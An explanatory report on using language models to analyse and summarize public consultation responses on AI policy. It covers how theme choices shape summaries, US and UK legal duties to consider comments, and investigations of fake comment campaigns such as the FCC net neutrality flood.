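# Using language models to gather and summarize public input on AI policy

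## How public consultations work and where language models enter

In a public consultation, a public body invites comments on a policy or proposal. Anyone may respond, and officials do not sample the population. Governments consult on housing plans, consumer law, power-plant licences and, increasingly, AI regulation. When thousands of responses arrive, officials struggle to read them all in time. Some now use language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of writing to produce and classify text. Canada did so with more than 11,300 submissions on its national AI strategy. Whether the resulting summaries represent the respondents, or the wider public, depends a good deal on how officials handle the responses between the closing date and the published reply.

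### The procedures and the people who use them

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* places consultation between two other levels of public involvement. At the lower level, the government only provides information, while at the higher level, citizens help set the agenda and shape the options. In a consultation, the government first defines the issue, then gives people the relevant material, collects their views, and reports back on the outcome.

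A request for information usually comes earlier, when the public body has questions but no proposal. The nearest formal equivalent in US rulemaking is the advance notice of proposed rulemaking. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), people can use it to improve a draft proposal or to argue that the agency should not issue a rule.

In notice and comment, the stricter US procedure that follows, an agency publishes a proposed rule with its reasoning, data and legal authority, and takes comments, generally for 30 to 60 days. The proposal, the comments and the final rule make up a public file called the docket. The agency must consider the comments, but it may not decide by counting those for and against. It has to reason from the whole record, so one comment with new evidence can in principle matter more than ten thousand without any. In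 the preamble to the final rule, the agency answers the major criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives. British departments publish a consultation report instead.

Respondents are self-selected, and the comments they submit vary widely. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, analysed 88,925 comments on five US climate and energy proposals. Their earlier work on such rules had put the share of comments from individuals at 98%. Most of those comments were copies of form letters based on fewer than ten templates, while companies and large campaign groups sent long technical documents.

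Five proposals in one field are a narrow sample. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies, although 30.6 million of them went to the Federal Communications Commission. They used a language model to label each comment's main concern and found that industry wrote mostly about costs (63%) and law firms about legal authority (67%). Labor unions wrote most often about safety (39%), while individuals' concerns varied widely. They also rated the comments' quality more favorably than Holm and Goodwin did, finding specialist knowledge in about 30% of them. Part of the difference is probably that Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments before analysing them, so a form letter with thousands of copies had little effect on the results.

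Reading all this by hand is slow. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)*, which reproduces an older British project description, 30,000 responses take about 25 analysts three months, or some 400 responses per analyst per month. It also reports that the British government runs 700 to 800 consultations a year at a cost of £80m. A later official page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, gives around 500 and £20m, so the cost figures are rough at best.

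### Ten responses to an invented question

Suppose a government asks whether employers should have to get an outside audit of an AI system before using it to screen job applicants, and it receives ten responses.

| No. | From | Response | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual | Hiring software discriminates. Make audits compulsory. | Support |
| 2 | Individual | Same text as 1 | Support |
| 3 | Individual | Same text as 1, plus: I am 58 and have not had an interview in a year. | Support |
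| 4 | Job seeker | The software turned me down in under a minute. Someone independent should check how it treats disabled people. | Support |
| 5 | Owner of a firm with 12 staff | An audit would cost more than the software does. | Oppose |
| 6 | Trade association, by PDF | Small firms cannot afford audits, and equality law already covers hiring. | Oppose |
| 7 | Software engineer | Suppliers update these systems every few weeks. Any audit will be out of date. | Oppose |
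| 8 | Trade union | Audit them, and give every rejected applicant an explanation. | Support |
| 9 | Individual | Yes. People should also know when software has judged them. | Support |
| 10 | Retired statistician | Employers will all buy the few systems that pass. Anyone those systems misjudge will find every door shut. | Unclear |

Stance here means support for or opposition to the proposal. The first three responses are a very small mass comment campaign, an organized effort in which many people send the same or nearly the same text. The last response is the unusual argument. Its sender shares the supporters' worry about applicants but points to a harm the audits themselves might cause.

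### From the inbox to the reply

Officials have to collect the responses, clean them, remove duplicates, draw up themes, assign responses to the themes, summarize the results and reply. A theme is a label for an argument or concern that several responses share. When language models do some of these steps, the sequence is a classification pipeline.

*Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process* (Parker, Miracle and colleagues, 2024) describes how staff begin processing public comments by hand in US environmental reviews. They number each letter and record its author and date. Then they read it, mark each passage that makes a distinct point, number those passages, and file each one under a subject.

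Collecting responses has changed least, since web portals already did most of it, while cleaning them has changed more. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built for the 4,325 responses to a European Commission call for evidence on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. About 94% were short web-form texts that needed little treatment. The PDFs went through character recognition, and ordinary code then removed repeated headers and near-empty pages. Each remaining paragraph got a score that rose with its length and share of letters and fell with its share of digits. Paragraphs below a threshold were not sent to the language model, except where needed to give each document a guaranteed minimum. Bertaglia and colleagues found the worst and least recoverable errors in these early steps. Tables and itemised recommendations score badly, and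 no prompt can fix a document whose columns the software has read straight across. Of the ten responses, only the trade association's is exposed to these errors. If the software runs its two columns together, the point about equality law may be lost before the text reaches any model.

Staff used to spot form letters by eye and set them aside. Software now does this by comparing texts, usually without a language model. For example, Spangher and colleagues grouped similar comments with a standard matching algorithm and took the arguments from representative comments in each group. If response 1 represents its group, the sentence in response 3 about being 58 is lost. Real campaign comments also include personal details like this. Holm and Goodwin quote one that opens with the writer's forty-odd years of cycling to work and then turns into a campaign letter. Whether the three copies should count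 as three responses or one is a separate question that a matching algorithm can't answer.

Language models have taken over most of the intellectual work of drawing up themes. Analysts used to read responses until they could write a list of themes, or start from a list based on earlier consultations. DSIT's *Consult*, the British science department's public record of its own tool, describes a different process. The model first classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, though Response 10 fits badly into either group. It then lists themes for batches of responses that share a stance, merges the lists, and rewords the result in neutral terms, so that "audits cost too much" becomes something like "cost of audits". Officials can edit the list.

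Bertaglia and colleagues gave their model seven categories from the Commission's framing and allowed it to add others. About 89% of the extracted items fell under the seven. The rest produced 1,458 new labels, many near-duplicates, which clustering and a manual check reduced to 224. These included age verification and censorship by payment processors, concerns that a fixed list would have missed. Similarly, response 10 would not fit a fixed list of "discrimination", "cost" and "transparency". The consultation was about consumer law, but the method can be applied to other subjects by changing the data and the list of topics in the prompt.

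In Consult, the model then assigns each response the themes that fit, which may be none or several, and gives a reason. People did this by hand inconsistently. When DSIT had two policy advisers label the same responses, they agreed on the themes only 62% of the time. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (Raab, Nally and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts on US environmental comments call each other "lumpers" and "splitters". A lumper would mark all of response 6 as one comment, presumably about cost, while a splitter would divide it in two and keep the point about equality law. The paper's application, CommentNEPA, uses a model to summarize each letter without regard to its author or tone, extract the concerns with supporting quotes, and sort those concerns into "bins" by following the experts' written guidance.

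Analysts used to write the summary as a long narrative report. CommentNEPA has a model summarize each bin, with citations to the letters. Bertaglia and colleagues allow no paraphrase and attach at least one verbatim quote to every topic. When they checked, 99.1% of the quotes matched the source text. This is good evidence that the quotes are real, but it doesn't show whether their labels are right or what the model left out.

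Other tools do not write summaries. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a British planning tool that sorts responses but does not weight the views in them. The London borough of Greenwich used it on 3,000 comments from 600 respondents, so a count of comments would overstate the number of people who responded.

Officials still write most of the replies, although PNNL (2025), the US national laboratory behind CommentNEPA, lists responding to comments among the tasks the application should help with. Unlike a summary, a reply takes a position. Spangher and colleagues estimate that US agencies agree with 25% of the comments they respond to, partly agree with 11% and disagree with 35%. In the invented case, the ministry would have to say why small firms should bear the cost and what it thinks of the statistician's warning, if the warning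 has not been lost at an earlier stage.

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to support comment analysis, according to Spangher and colleagues. The British government has a waitlist for its tool, *Consult* (2026), and plans a full rollout across government in 2027, according to the tool's sign-up page.

### Two summaries of the same ten responses

Take two lists of themes, either of which a competent analyst or model might produce.

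| List | Theme | Responses | Count | Count with copies as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Fairness to applicants | 1–4, 8, 9, 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Broad | Practicality of audits | 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Narrow | Discrimination | 1–4 | 4 | 2 |
| Narrow | Telling applicants about decisions | 8, 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow | Cost to small firms | 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Narrow | Existing law | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow | Speed of software updates | 7 | 1 | 1 |
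| Narrow | Same few systems everywhere | 10 | 1 | 1 |

A summary based on the broad list might read, "Seven of ten respondents raised fairness to applicants, and six supported audits. Three doubted that audits were practical." One based on the narrow list might read, "Discrimination was the most common concern, with four responses. Two respondents wanted applicants to know more about decisions, and two pointed to the cost for small firms. Three arguments came from one respondent each: that existing law is enough, that software changes too fast for audits, and that audits could leave all employers with the same few systems."

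Every statement in both summaries is true. But the first counts the statistician, who never endorsed audits, in a large majority for fairness, and a minister reading it would not learn of the warning. The second includes the warning but omits the six-to-three split. Its claim that discrimination is the most common concern also depends on counting every copy of the form letter. Counting the copies once reduces discrimination from four to two, level with two other themes. Nobody made a mistake, but the summaries differ because of choices made before the writing, and a reader of only one summary could not tell that anyone had made those choices.

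*When Models Disagree* (2026) responds to this problem by comparing what several models and prompts produce from the same comments, rather than picking the model with the best accuracy score. Human analysts then look into the differences. This seems sensible for theme lists, since measuring accuracy requires a correct list to compare them with.

### Faithful to the responses, representative of the public

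People who ask whether a summary is "representative" may be asking how well it preserves what respondents said, including rare arguments (fidelity to the submissions). They may instead be asking how closely the collected views match those of the whole public (representativeness of the population).

If a random-sample survey found 45% of adults in favour of audits, the statement that six of ten respondents support them would still accurately describe the ten responses, but it would be a poor estimate of public opinion. A better model could not correct that estimate, because the missing people never wrote. Many applicants do not know that software screened them, and three of the six supporters came through one campaign. The survey would measure support far better, but it would very likely miss the argument in response 10.

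Whether officials need a representative sample depends on what they want from a consultation. An agency running a notice-and-comment process is looking for arguments and evidence, so it can do without a representative sample as long as it doesn't miss the good arguments and evidence. A request for information on AI strategy may have no rule against tallying responses, and readers can easily mistake a phrase like "most respondents favoured" for a claim about the whole country.

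One test for any use of language models on consultation responses is whether it represents the public accurately. The summary should keep what respondents said, including views that only a small share of them hold, and nobody should claim more about the public than responses from people who chose to take part can support.

Another test is whether a pipeline resists manipulation. Three real people who send the same letter are participating legitimately. But the same letter could arrive three thousand times under the names of people who never sent it, or software could write three thousand differently worded versions that no duplicate check would catch. A pipeline passes if fake submissions like these cannot change the themes, the counts or the wording of the summary without officials noticing.

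The last is accountability, which depends heavily on traceability, the ability to trace a statement in a summary back to the responses it is based on. The statistician should be able to find out what happened to response 10, and a named official should have to answer for it if the argument was lost. In May 2025, DSIT listed among the risks of Consult unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while making sure that all responses are still properly read and considered.

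## What officials owe to people who comment: the legal and democratic arguments

The retired statistician who sent response 10 warned that employers may all end up with the same few systems. If the invented proposal on hiring audits were a US federal rule, officials would have to consider that warning and very probably publish an answer. The 58-year-old who added one sentence to a form letter could expect much less. Judges drew this line deliberately, and much of the dispute over machine summaries is about whether they drew it in the right place.

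### The duty to consider and the duty to answer

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute behind notice and comment, requires an agency to let interested people submit "written data, views, or arguments". The Act does not mention replying to them, but the agency must consider "the relevant matter presented" and then publish a concise general statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

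Judges created agencies' duty to reply to public comments. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, traces the usual test for which comments need a reply to a footnote in Home Box Office v. FCC, a 1977 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. Agencies may ignore most comments but must answer significant ones. A comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that would, if adopted, require a change in the proposed rule or cast doubt on whether the agency's position is reasonable. Pure speculation, with no facts or policy reasoning behind it, does not count. If the agency does not answer a significant comment, a court can strike down the rule as "arbitrary and capricious".

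An agency that leaves even one point unanswered may be unable to enforce its rule. In United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products, a 1977 case, commenters had told the Food and Drug Administration that its proposed heating requirements for smoked fish would ruin whitefish as a product. The agency never answered them, and the appeals court in New York refused to enforce the rule against whitefish.

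The leading recent case is Ohio v. EPA (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had made one air-pollution plan for 23 states and set its requirements by what was cost-effective across the whole group. Commenters had warned that the calculation might change if some states dropped out, and court orders soon removed about half of them. The agency added a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states. The Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the plan during the litigation, because the agency had not explained why the same measures would still be cost-effective with fewer states. The dissenters thought that no comment had raised the objection clearly enough. The justices had the comments in front of them and still disagreed about whether a few passages contained a significant point. A model that sorts thousands of responses constantly makes judgements of this kind without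 anyone noticing.

According to Levin (2025), courts long treated the duty to respond to comments as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary. In Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015), however, the Supreme Court described it as one of the steps of notice and comment. The difference could matter when software misses a comment. If responding is a required step, an agency that skips it may have broken the law even if its rule is otherwise sensible.

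The number of people who make a point does not matter under this test. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from the early months of ChatGPT, observes that the law generally does not let agencies factor in public opinion, and Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, find that the APA does not require agencies even to consider volume. Of the ten responses, the second copy of the form letter therefore adds no legal weight, and the ones with the most weight are those counted once under the narrow list of themes: the points about existing equality law and the speed of software updates, and the statistician's warning.

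The duty to respond to comments covers only some AI policy. Corcoran notes that the APA exempts general statements of policy from notice and comment. A US agency that asks the public for ideas about a national AI strategy is not proposing a rule, so the APA does not require it to answer them. Most of the case law on this duty concerns subjects such as pollution, food and broadcasting, and it applies to AI only when an agency proposes a binding AI rule.

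### Whether software may do the reading

In June 2011, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements, considered whether a person has to read every comment. In a nonbinding recommendation, printed in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2011), ACUS concluded that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider all comments but does not require them to make sure that a person reads each one of "multiple identical or nearly identical comments". It encouraged agencies that receive many comments to consider "reliable comment analysis software".

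Under that advice, staff could read response 1 and skip response 2. They could perhaps skip response 3 too, although "nearly identical" fits it less well because it also reports a year without an interview. The advice does not justify leaving response 10 to a machine. It also does not solve the problem of volume in the largest cases. The Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on its 2017 internet rules, and Corcoran, using figures from the Pew Research Center, puts the unique ones at about 1.3 million. ACUS returned to mass and computer-generated comments in its Recommendation 2021-1, but the 2011 text is still the obvious starting point for anyone who wants software to read comments.

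There is a reasonable argument for going further than ACUS did. The APA requires agencies to consider comments but does not mention reading them. In Vermont Yankee (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to add procedures to those in the Act, so a court would have trouble requiring a person to look at every page. Agency heads have never read the comments themselves. Corcoran reports that some agencies already pay contractors to sort submissions into themes. And in Morgan v. United States (1936), a case about livestock charges, the Supreme Court accepted that subordinates may sift and analyse evidence for the official who decides. If a contractor's junior analyst may summarize a thousand letters in a memo, it is hard to see why a model that does the job as well may not do the same. The disagreements between DSIT's two policy advisers showed that the human standard is not especially high.

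The opposing argument also relies on Morgan, which held that the person who decides must consider and appraise the evidence. Lawyers still quote its line that "the one who decides must hear." On this view, considering an argument means being open to changing one's mind because of it. A model has no decision to change, so a person must still consider the argument, and someone who is given only the model's description can consider only what it contains. The subordinates in Morgan were also people who knew the statute and could tell their superior that an odd letter was worth reading. Brookings describes the worry as a question of who should do the government's "thinking work", and compares it with an older dispute about whether contractors should draft rules.

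How far this applies depends on what the software does. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* objects to a plan at the US Department of Transportation. According to the reports the article discusses, models would play the leading part in making rules, and staff feared that they would only proofread. Sorting comments is a much smaller role, but it still involves judgement. When a model files response 10 under "fairness to applicants", it in effect treats the statistician's point as the same as the job seeker's. This is close to the legal judgement about significance, and nobody in the agency has made it.

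The human-mind argument looks too strong if it means that a person must read all 1.3 million comments, since much of what agencies did before language models would also break that rule. It is more convincing if it means that an official, not a program, should decide whether a point is significant enough to need an answer. An official can only do that with access to the original wording. Corcoran, who wrote about an older technique called sentiment analysis, similarly argues that decision-makers should understand what is in each "bucket" of comments and weigh the arguments separately from the number of people behind them.

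The doctrine developed when most rules drew few comments. Corcoran cites studies that found an average of 25 comments on significant environmental rules in 1989, and 33 on a sample of 42 rules from 14 agencies in 1996. For most rules, considering every comment meant reading every comment, so courts had little reason to distinguish the two.

### What a court could review

Suppose the model misfiles response 10, the summary omits the warning, and the preamble to the final rule doesn't address it. An employers' association sues. It can generally rely on a point that somebody else raised, so it shows the judges the statistician's comment and points out that the preamble doesn't answer it. The judges don't need to know anything about the software. If the point was significant, the agency should have answered it, and a model's mistake is no better a defence than an employee's. Government lawyers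 can't supply the missing answer in court, because judges assess a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it made it. The judges may then set the rule aside or send it back to the agency while it stays in force.

A partly accurate summary is a harder case. If the agency writes in the preamble that commenters were worried about fairness, and replies that audits will make hiring fairer, it has answered the job seeker but not the statistician, who thinks audits could make things worse. Ohio v. EPA suggests that a reply that misses the point is little better than no reply, although the dissent shows how readily judges can disagree about what the point was.

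A litigant who can't identify a missed comment, and objects only that a model did the reading, has a much weaker case. In a later round of the Morgan litigation, in 1941, the Supreme Court refused to let parties probe an official's mental processes, and courts still want strong evidence of bad faith before they allow it. It is less clear whether that protection extends to prompts and output logs, which are not anyone's mental processes but which agencies could argue are internal working papers. *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, by Jones and Ünel, raises agencies' reliance on AI to develop rules as a fundamental legal question and warns that more efficiency may mean less transparency.

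Corcoran is hopeful about judicial review. Judges can't examine a million comments, but a report that sorts them into groups, with the agency's answer to each group, might give a court a more manageable record than it has now. Comments too slight to need an answer on their own might even get one as part of a group. The record would have to explain how the system classified the comments, and Corcoran concedes that this may be "easier said than done". A post on the administrative-law blog Notice & Comment points out that, under the procurement rules for commercial products, the government is badly placed to compel a supplier to disclose training data, model weights or audit logs. The post concludes that agencies generally cannot buy a model this way, use it in rulemaking and still comply with the APA. That conclusion seems too sweeping for comment sorting, where a court can compare input with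 output without seeing the weights, but it is stronger where a model helps to choose the content of a rule.

Such warnings became common in 2026, though they are predictions by people who know the field rather than court rulings. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported concern that AI could make the Trump administration's deregulatory decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials told Bloomberg that courts might overturn actions in which agencies had used AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The same report describes a generative AI tool that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses to analyse public comments.

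Litigation is also an uneven safeguard, because somebody has to notice the missing comment, have a legal interest in the rule and pay for lawyers. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, find that industry voices dominate most rulemakings, and that in many no citizens or public interest groups take part. An agency that tunes its pipeline to avoid losing in court would presumably take more care over comments from organizations that sue than over comments from individuals who won't.

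ACUS has now reopened the subject. On October 26, 2026, it published *Processing Public Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a request for public input on how agencies should collect comments, make them available and answer them. Responses are due December 28, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The project, as described in Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), covers how agencies organize the work, use contractors, and buy and use AI tools to receive, analyse and respond to comments. ACUS wants a consultant's report before it takes the matter to a full session, which it expects to do in December 2027 or June 2028. Agencies that use such tools now will have worked for a year or two without ACUS's advice, which, like the 2011 recommendation, will not be binding.

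### The British comparison

Britain has no general equivalent of notice and comment. Judges instead apply the four Gunning principles, named after the claimant in a 1985 case about school reorganization in the London borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the responses conscientiously into account. The Supreme Court endorsed these principles in Moseley v. Haringey (2014). They can apply even when a body consults voluntarily, so they are more relevant than the APA to a consultation on AI strategy.

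The fourth principle requires the decision-maker to give responses genuine consideration, but not to reply to each significant point. In practice, whether this has happened often depends on the papers that went to the minister. English courts accept that ministers rely on officials' summaries, as long as a summary includes everything the minister is legally required to consider. A machine-written summary could therefore become the central evidence in a British case, while an American court would mostly examine the comment and the preamble instead. This probably explains why DSIT listed the proper consideration of responses among the legal concerns about Consult.

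### What comments are for

Beneath the legal rules lies a disagreement about why governments invite comments in the first place.

US law mostly treats comments as information for an agency that has a problem to solve under a statute and knows less than it needs to. As Corcoran points out, the agency's staff may hold unexamined biases, may not have thought of a workable solution, and may listen too much to the companies they deal with every week. Comments correct this by bringing in facts and arguments from outside. The number of comments doesn't matter for this purpose, because a fact is no truer when ten thousand people send it. Ignoring volume also protects people without an organization behind them, since a statistician with a good argument counts for as much as the best-funded campaign.

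If this is right, a machine summary can drop the totals and merge the duplicates, but it must keep every distinct argument. Average accuracy is then a poor guide to quality, because a pipeline that labels 99% of comments correctly but loses response 10 has not given the agency what it needed. Corcoran calls this the needle-in-a-haystack problem and doubts that any system can guarantee to find the needle without giving up the efficiency that was the reason for using it. One weakness of this position is that how often commenters report something is also information. If four hundred job seekers separately report a rejection within a minute, the agency learns something it would not have learned from one report, even if it can't turn the number into a rate.

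Mendelson (2011), a law professor at the University of Michigan, is the best-known defender of mass comments as an expression of what the public wants. Many regulatory decisions involve questions of value that expertise does not settle, such as how much money a gain in safety is worth, or whether it is acceptable for software to reject a person with no human involved. Congress has left many of these questions to unelected officials. What the public values is surely relevant to them, and the APA invites "views" as well as data and arguments. An agency makes participation something of a pretence if it answers a trade association's technical appendix at length but passes over the comments of half a million citizens in a sentence. Mendelson wants agencies to acknowledge such comments and give reasons if they decide against them, not to hold a vote.

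Critics reply that the people who comment are not a cross-section of the public. Rossi and Stack describe notice and comment as "not a representative process", and Corcoran adds that millions of comments can just as easily express the interests of a minority as those of the majority. This is a good objection to treating a comment total as an opinion poll, but a much weaker one to the more modest claim that officials should notice and answer a large number of people who object.

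A summary that serves this position has to report how many people took each stance, with and without campaign copies, although the information view would discard those numbers. The respondents also have to be real. An agency can use a sound argument whoever sent it, and Corcoran notes that the APA does not require commenters to identify themselves, but a count of supporters is worthless if the names are false. A Guardian essay by the philosopher Seth Lazar is titled *Can we really trust AI to channel the public's voice for ministers?* If comments carry the public's voice, whoever writes the summary decides how much of it ministers hear and which parts get the most emphasis. Civil servants have always had that power, but they are answerable for how they use it.

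A third view, which Weinberg (2012) argues for in *The Right To Be Taken Seriously*, is that government owes citizens consideration as moral agents, whether or not it can use what they send. Corcoran, who builds on this, recounts that early US Congresses had citizens' petitions read on the floor of the House or Senate, and that most petitions received a written report. Modern courts find no duty in the Constitution to listen or reply, so the comment process is one of the few places where some of this practice survives. In response 3, the sentence about being 58 contains no new argument, and leaving it out would barely change a count, but the sender presumably wanted someone in government to know it. Corcoran thinks that even a model that captured every argument perfectly would not provide this, because having one's views coded and aggregated differs in kind from having one's words read.

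No summary can meet that standard, whoever writes it, so the argument is rather broad and applies to contractors' spreadsheets too. Corcoran also admits that people won't feel slighted if they don't know how the agency handled their comments, though that doesn't mean the agency took them seriously. The argument does support having people read some of the original responses, including the personal additions to form letters, and telling respondents honestly what a machine did. Software might help with the reading. A program that removes the shared text from form letters and gives an official the few hundred sentences that people added would do more for response 3 than the old habit of setting all the letters aside.

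Governments usually defend these tools on grounds of efficiency, but the argument is stronger than they tend to make it. Reading by hand is slow, and tired people skim. Delaying a rule leaves the people it would protect at risk for longer, and a department that can't afford to read responses will be tempted to consult less. Corcoran argues that agencies can use the time they save for closer human analysis of the comments that need it. People who hold any of the three views of what comments are for could accept that arrangement.

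This depends on officials using the time they save on sorting to look again at individual comments. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 promises to serve the public "with far greater efficiency and effectiveness", and an April 2025 budget-office memorandum encourages agencies to expand their use of AI, as the advocacy group Public Citizen notes. Undark (2026) reported that the Department of Transportation aimed to get from an idea to a complete draft rule in 30 days, with a model taking no more than 20 minutes to write the draft. Although that plan was for writing rules rather than reading comments, an agency in that much of a hurry is unlikely to use the saved hours to reread a comment such as response 10.

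## What investigations of comment floods found

An agency in a hurry is also unlikely to check whether the people named on its comments sent them. Journalists, prosecutors and agency staff have checked in a few American cases, mostly after the agency had made its decision. Those cases concerned broadband, air pollution and energy rather than AI, but the senders' methods would work on almost any subject. In the largest case, the senders did not use language models.

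### Net neutrality: 18 million fakes among 22 million comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. New York Attorney General Letitia James's office investigated the public comments on the proposal and concluded in *Fake Comments*, published in May 2021, that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

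| Fake comments | Position | Who sent them | Names on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | For repeal | Firms hired by a broadband industry campaign | Real people who had not agreed |
| 7.7 million | Against repeal | One college student | Invented |
| 1.6 million | Against repeal | Unknown | Invented |

The industry campaign belonged to Broadband for America, a coalition of large internet providers and trade groups. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), it paid $4.2 million for the 8.5 million comments, or about 50 cents each. At that price, matching the number of comments Canada received on its AI strategy would cost less than $6,000.

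The coalition hired six lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details for advertisers. The firms were supposed to offer gift cards and other prizes to people who agreed to send a comment. Instead they largely fabricated these agreements, using names and addresses they had obtained elsewhere, some from a data breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud and did not find that they had broken the law. Three of the lead generators (Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media) agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

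The fake comments were split almost evenly, with 9.3 million against repeal and 8.5 million for it. They still distorted the overall result, because adding so many almost evenly split comments pulls any total towards an even split. For example, if nine in ten of the remaining 4 million or so comments opposed repeal, including the fakes would lower opposition to about six in ten.

Early on, people found comments they had not written filed under their names, including the senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* found that 57% of comments used temporary or duplicate email addresses and that seven texts made up 38% of all submissions. Neither figure proves fraud, since couples share email addresses and form letters are legitimate. Fortune (2017) reported in November that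 the data scientist Jeff Kao had compared the comments by meaning as well as by identical wording, and thought that more than a million were probably fake.

The day before the FCC's vote that December, 18 state attorneys general asked it to wait. They too thought there might be over a million fake comments, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*. The FCC voted on schedule and repealed the rules. A year later, its chair, Ajit Pai, acknowledged millions of fraudulent comments, according to Fleishman (2018), *FCC Chair Ajit Pai Admits Millions of Russian and Fake Comments*. Half a million of them came from Russian email addresses, though an address is weak evidence of where a sender lives. Journalists traced much of the industry operation in 2019, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. The full estimate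 came more than three years after the repeal, from an office with the legal power to demand companies' emails, invoices and data files.

The FCC did not try to separate real comments from fake ones before it decided. In the repeal order, it said that false names had not stopped it from finding and answering the material issues. That position fits the courts' focus on significant points, though it would hardly satisfy Mendelson and others who defend mass comments.

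### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

Six weeks after the New York findings, the Administrative Conference of the United States adopted Recommendation 2021-1, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). It separates mass comments from two other kinds that people often confuse with them: computer-generated comments, whose substance software wrote, and falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who did not submit them. Steven Balla and six colleagues, who wrote the background report, call the last kind "malattributed", according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments*.

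A comment can belong to any combination of these categories. The three copies of the form letter about hiring audits are only mass comments. If someone has a chatbot write an objection and signs their own name, the comment is computer-generated but not falsely attributed. The broadband industry's comments were both mass and falsely attributed. The student automated the sending of comments, which is different from having software write them.

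ACUS recommends different treatment for mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. For mass comments, agencies should use software that groups duplicates, and may post one copy online if the published total counts the rest. They should flag computer-generated comments or store them separately, and consider using a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that the submitter is human. People who find their names on comments they never sent should be able to report them, even after the deadline, and ask the agency to remove or anonymize them. An agency may still rely on a computer-generated or falsely attributed comment if it says so in the final rule.

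Reporting works only when a real person comes across the comment. Nobody could have reported the student's 7.7 million comments, because the people named on them did not exist.

ACUS took no position on how much weight each kind of comment deserves, or on whether the number of comments should matter at all. Randolph May, a senior fellow of the conference who had filed comments in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, supported the recommendation on that understanding. He did not want it to encourage the belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite. His statement describes the whole 2017 flood as "mass, computer-generated form comments", which mixes up categories that the recommendation separates.

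### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036, with a fee on each gas appliance. More than 20,000 emails opposed the plan, whereas an ordinary agenda item draws fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5 in June.

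Eight months later, the Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself an AI-powered advocacy platform. Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, and he did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told a trade magazine that CiviClick had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If every email was genuine, about 4% of those people responded, which could be plausible for a list of people who have joined campaigns before.

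Some of the emails looked suspicious. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names. A platform that sends messages on behalf of its users might produce that pattern without any fraud, so staff wrote to 172 of the named senders to check. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a letter and three said they knew nothing about it.

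Three denials in five replies are too few to show that most of the comments were falsely attributed. The exact 95% interval runs from 14.7% to 94.7%. If the true rate were 14.7%, three or more denials in five replies would occur only one time in forty, and three or fewer would be just as rare if it were 94.7%. For 20,000 emails, the interval corresponds to about 3,000 to 19,000 falsely attributed comments.

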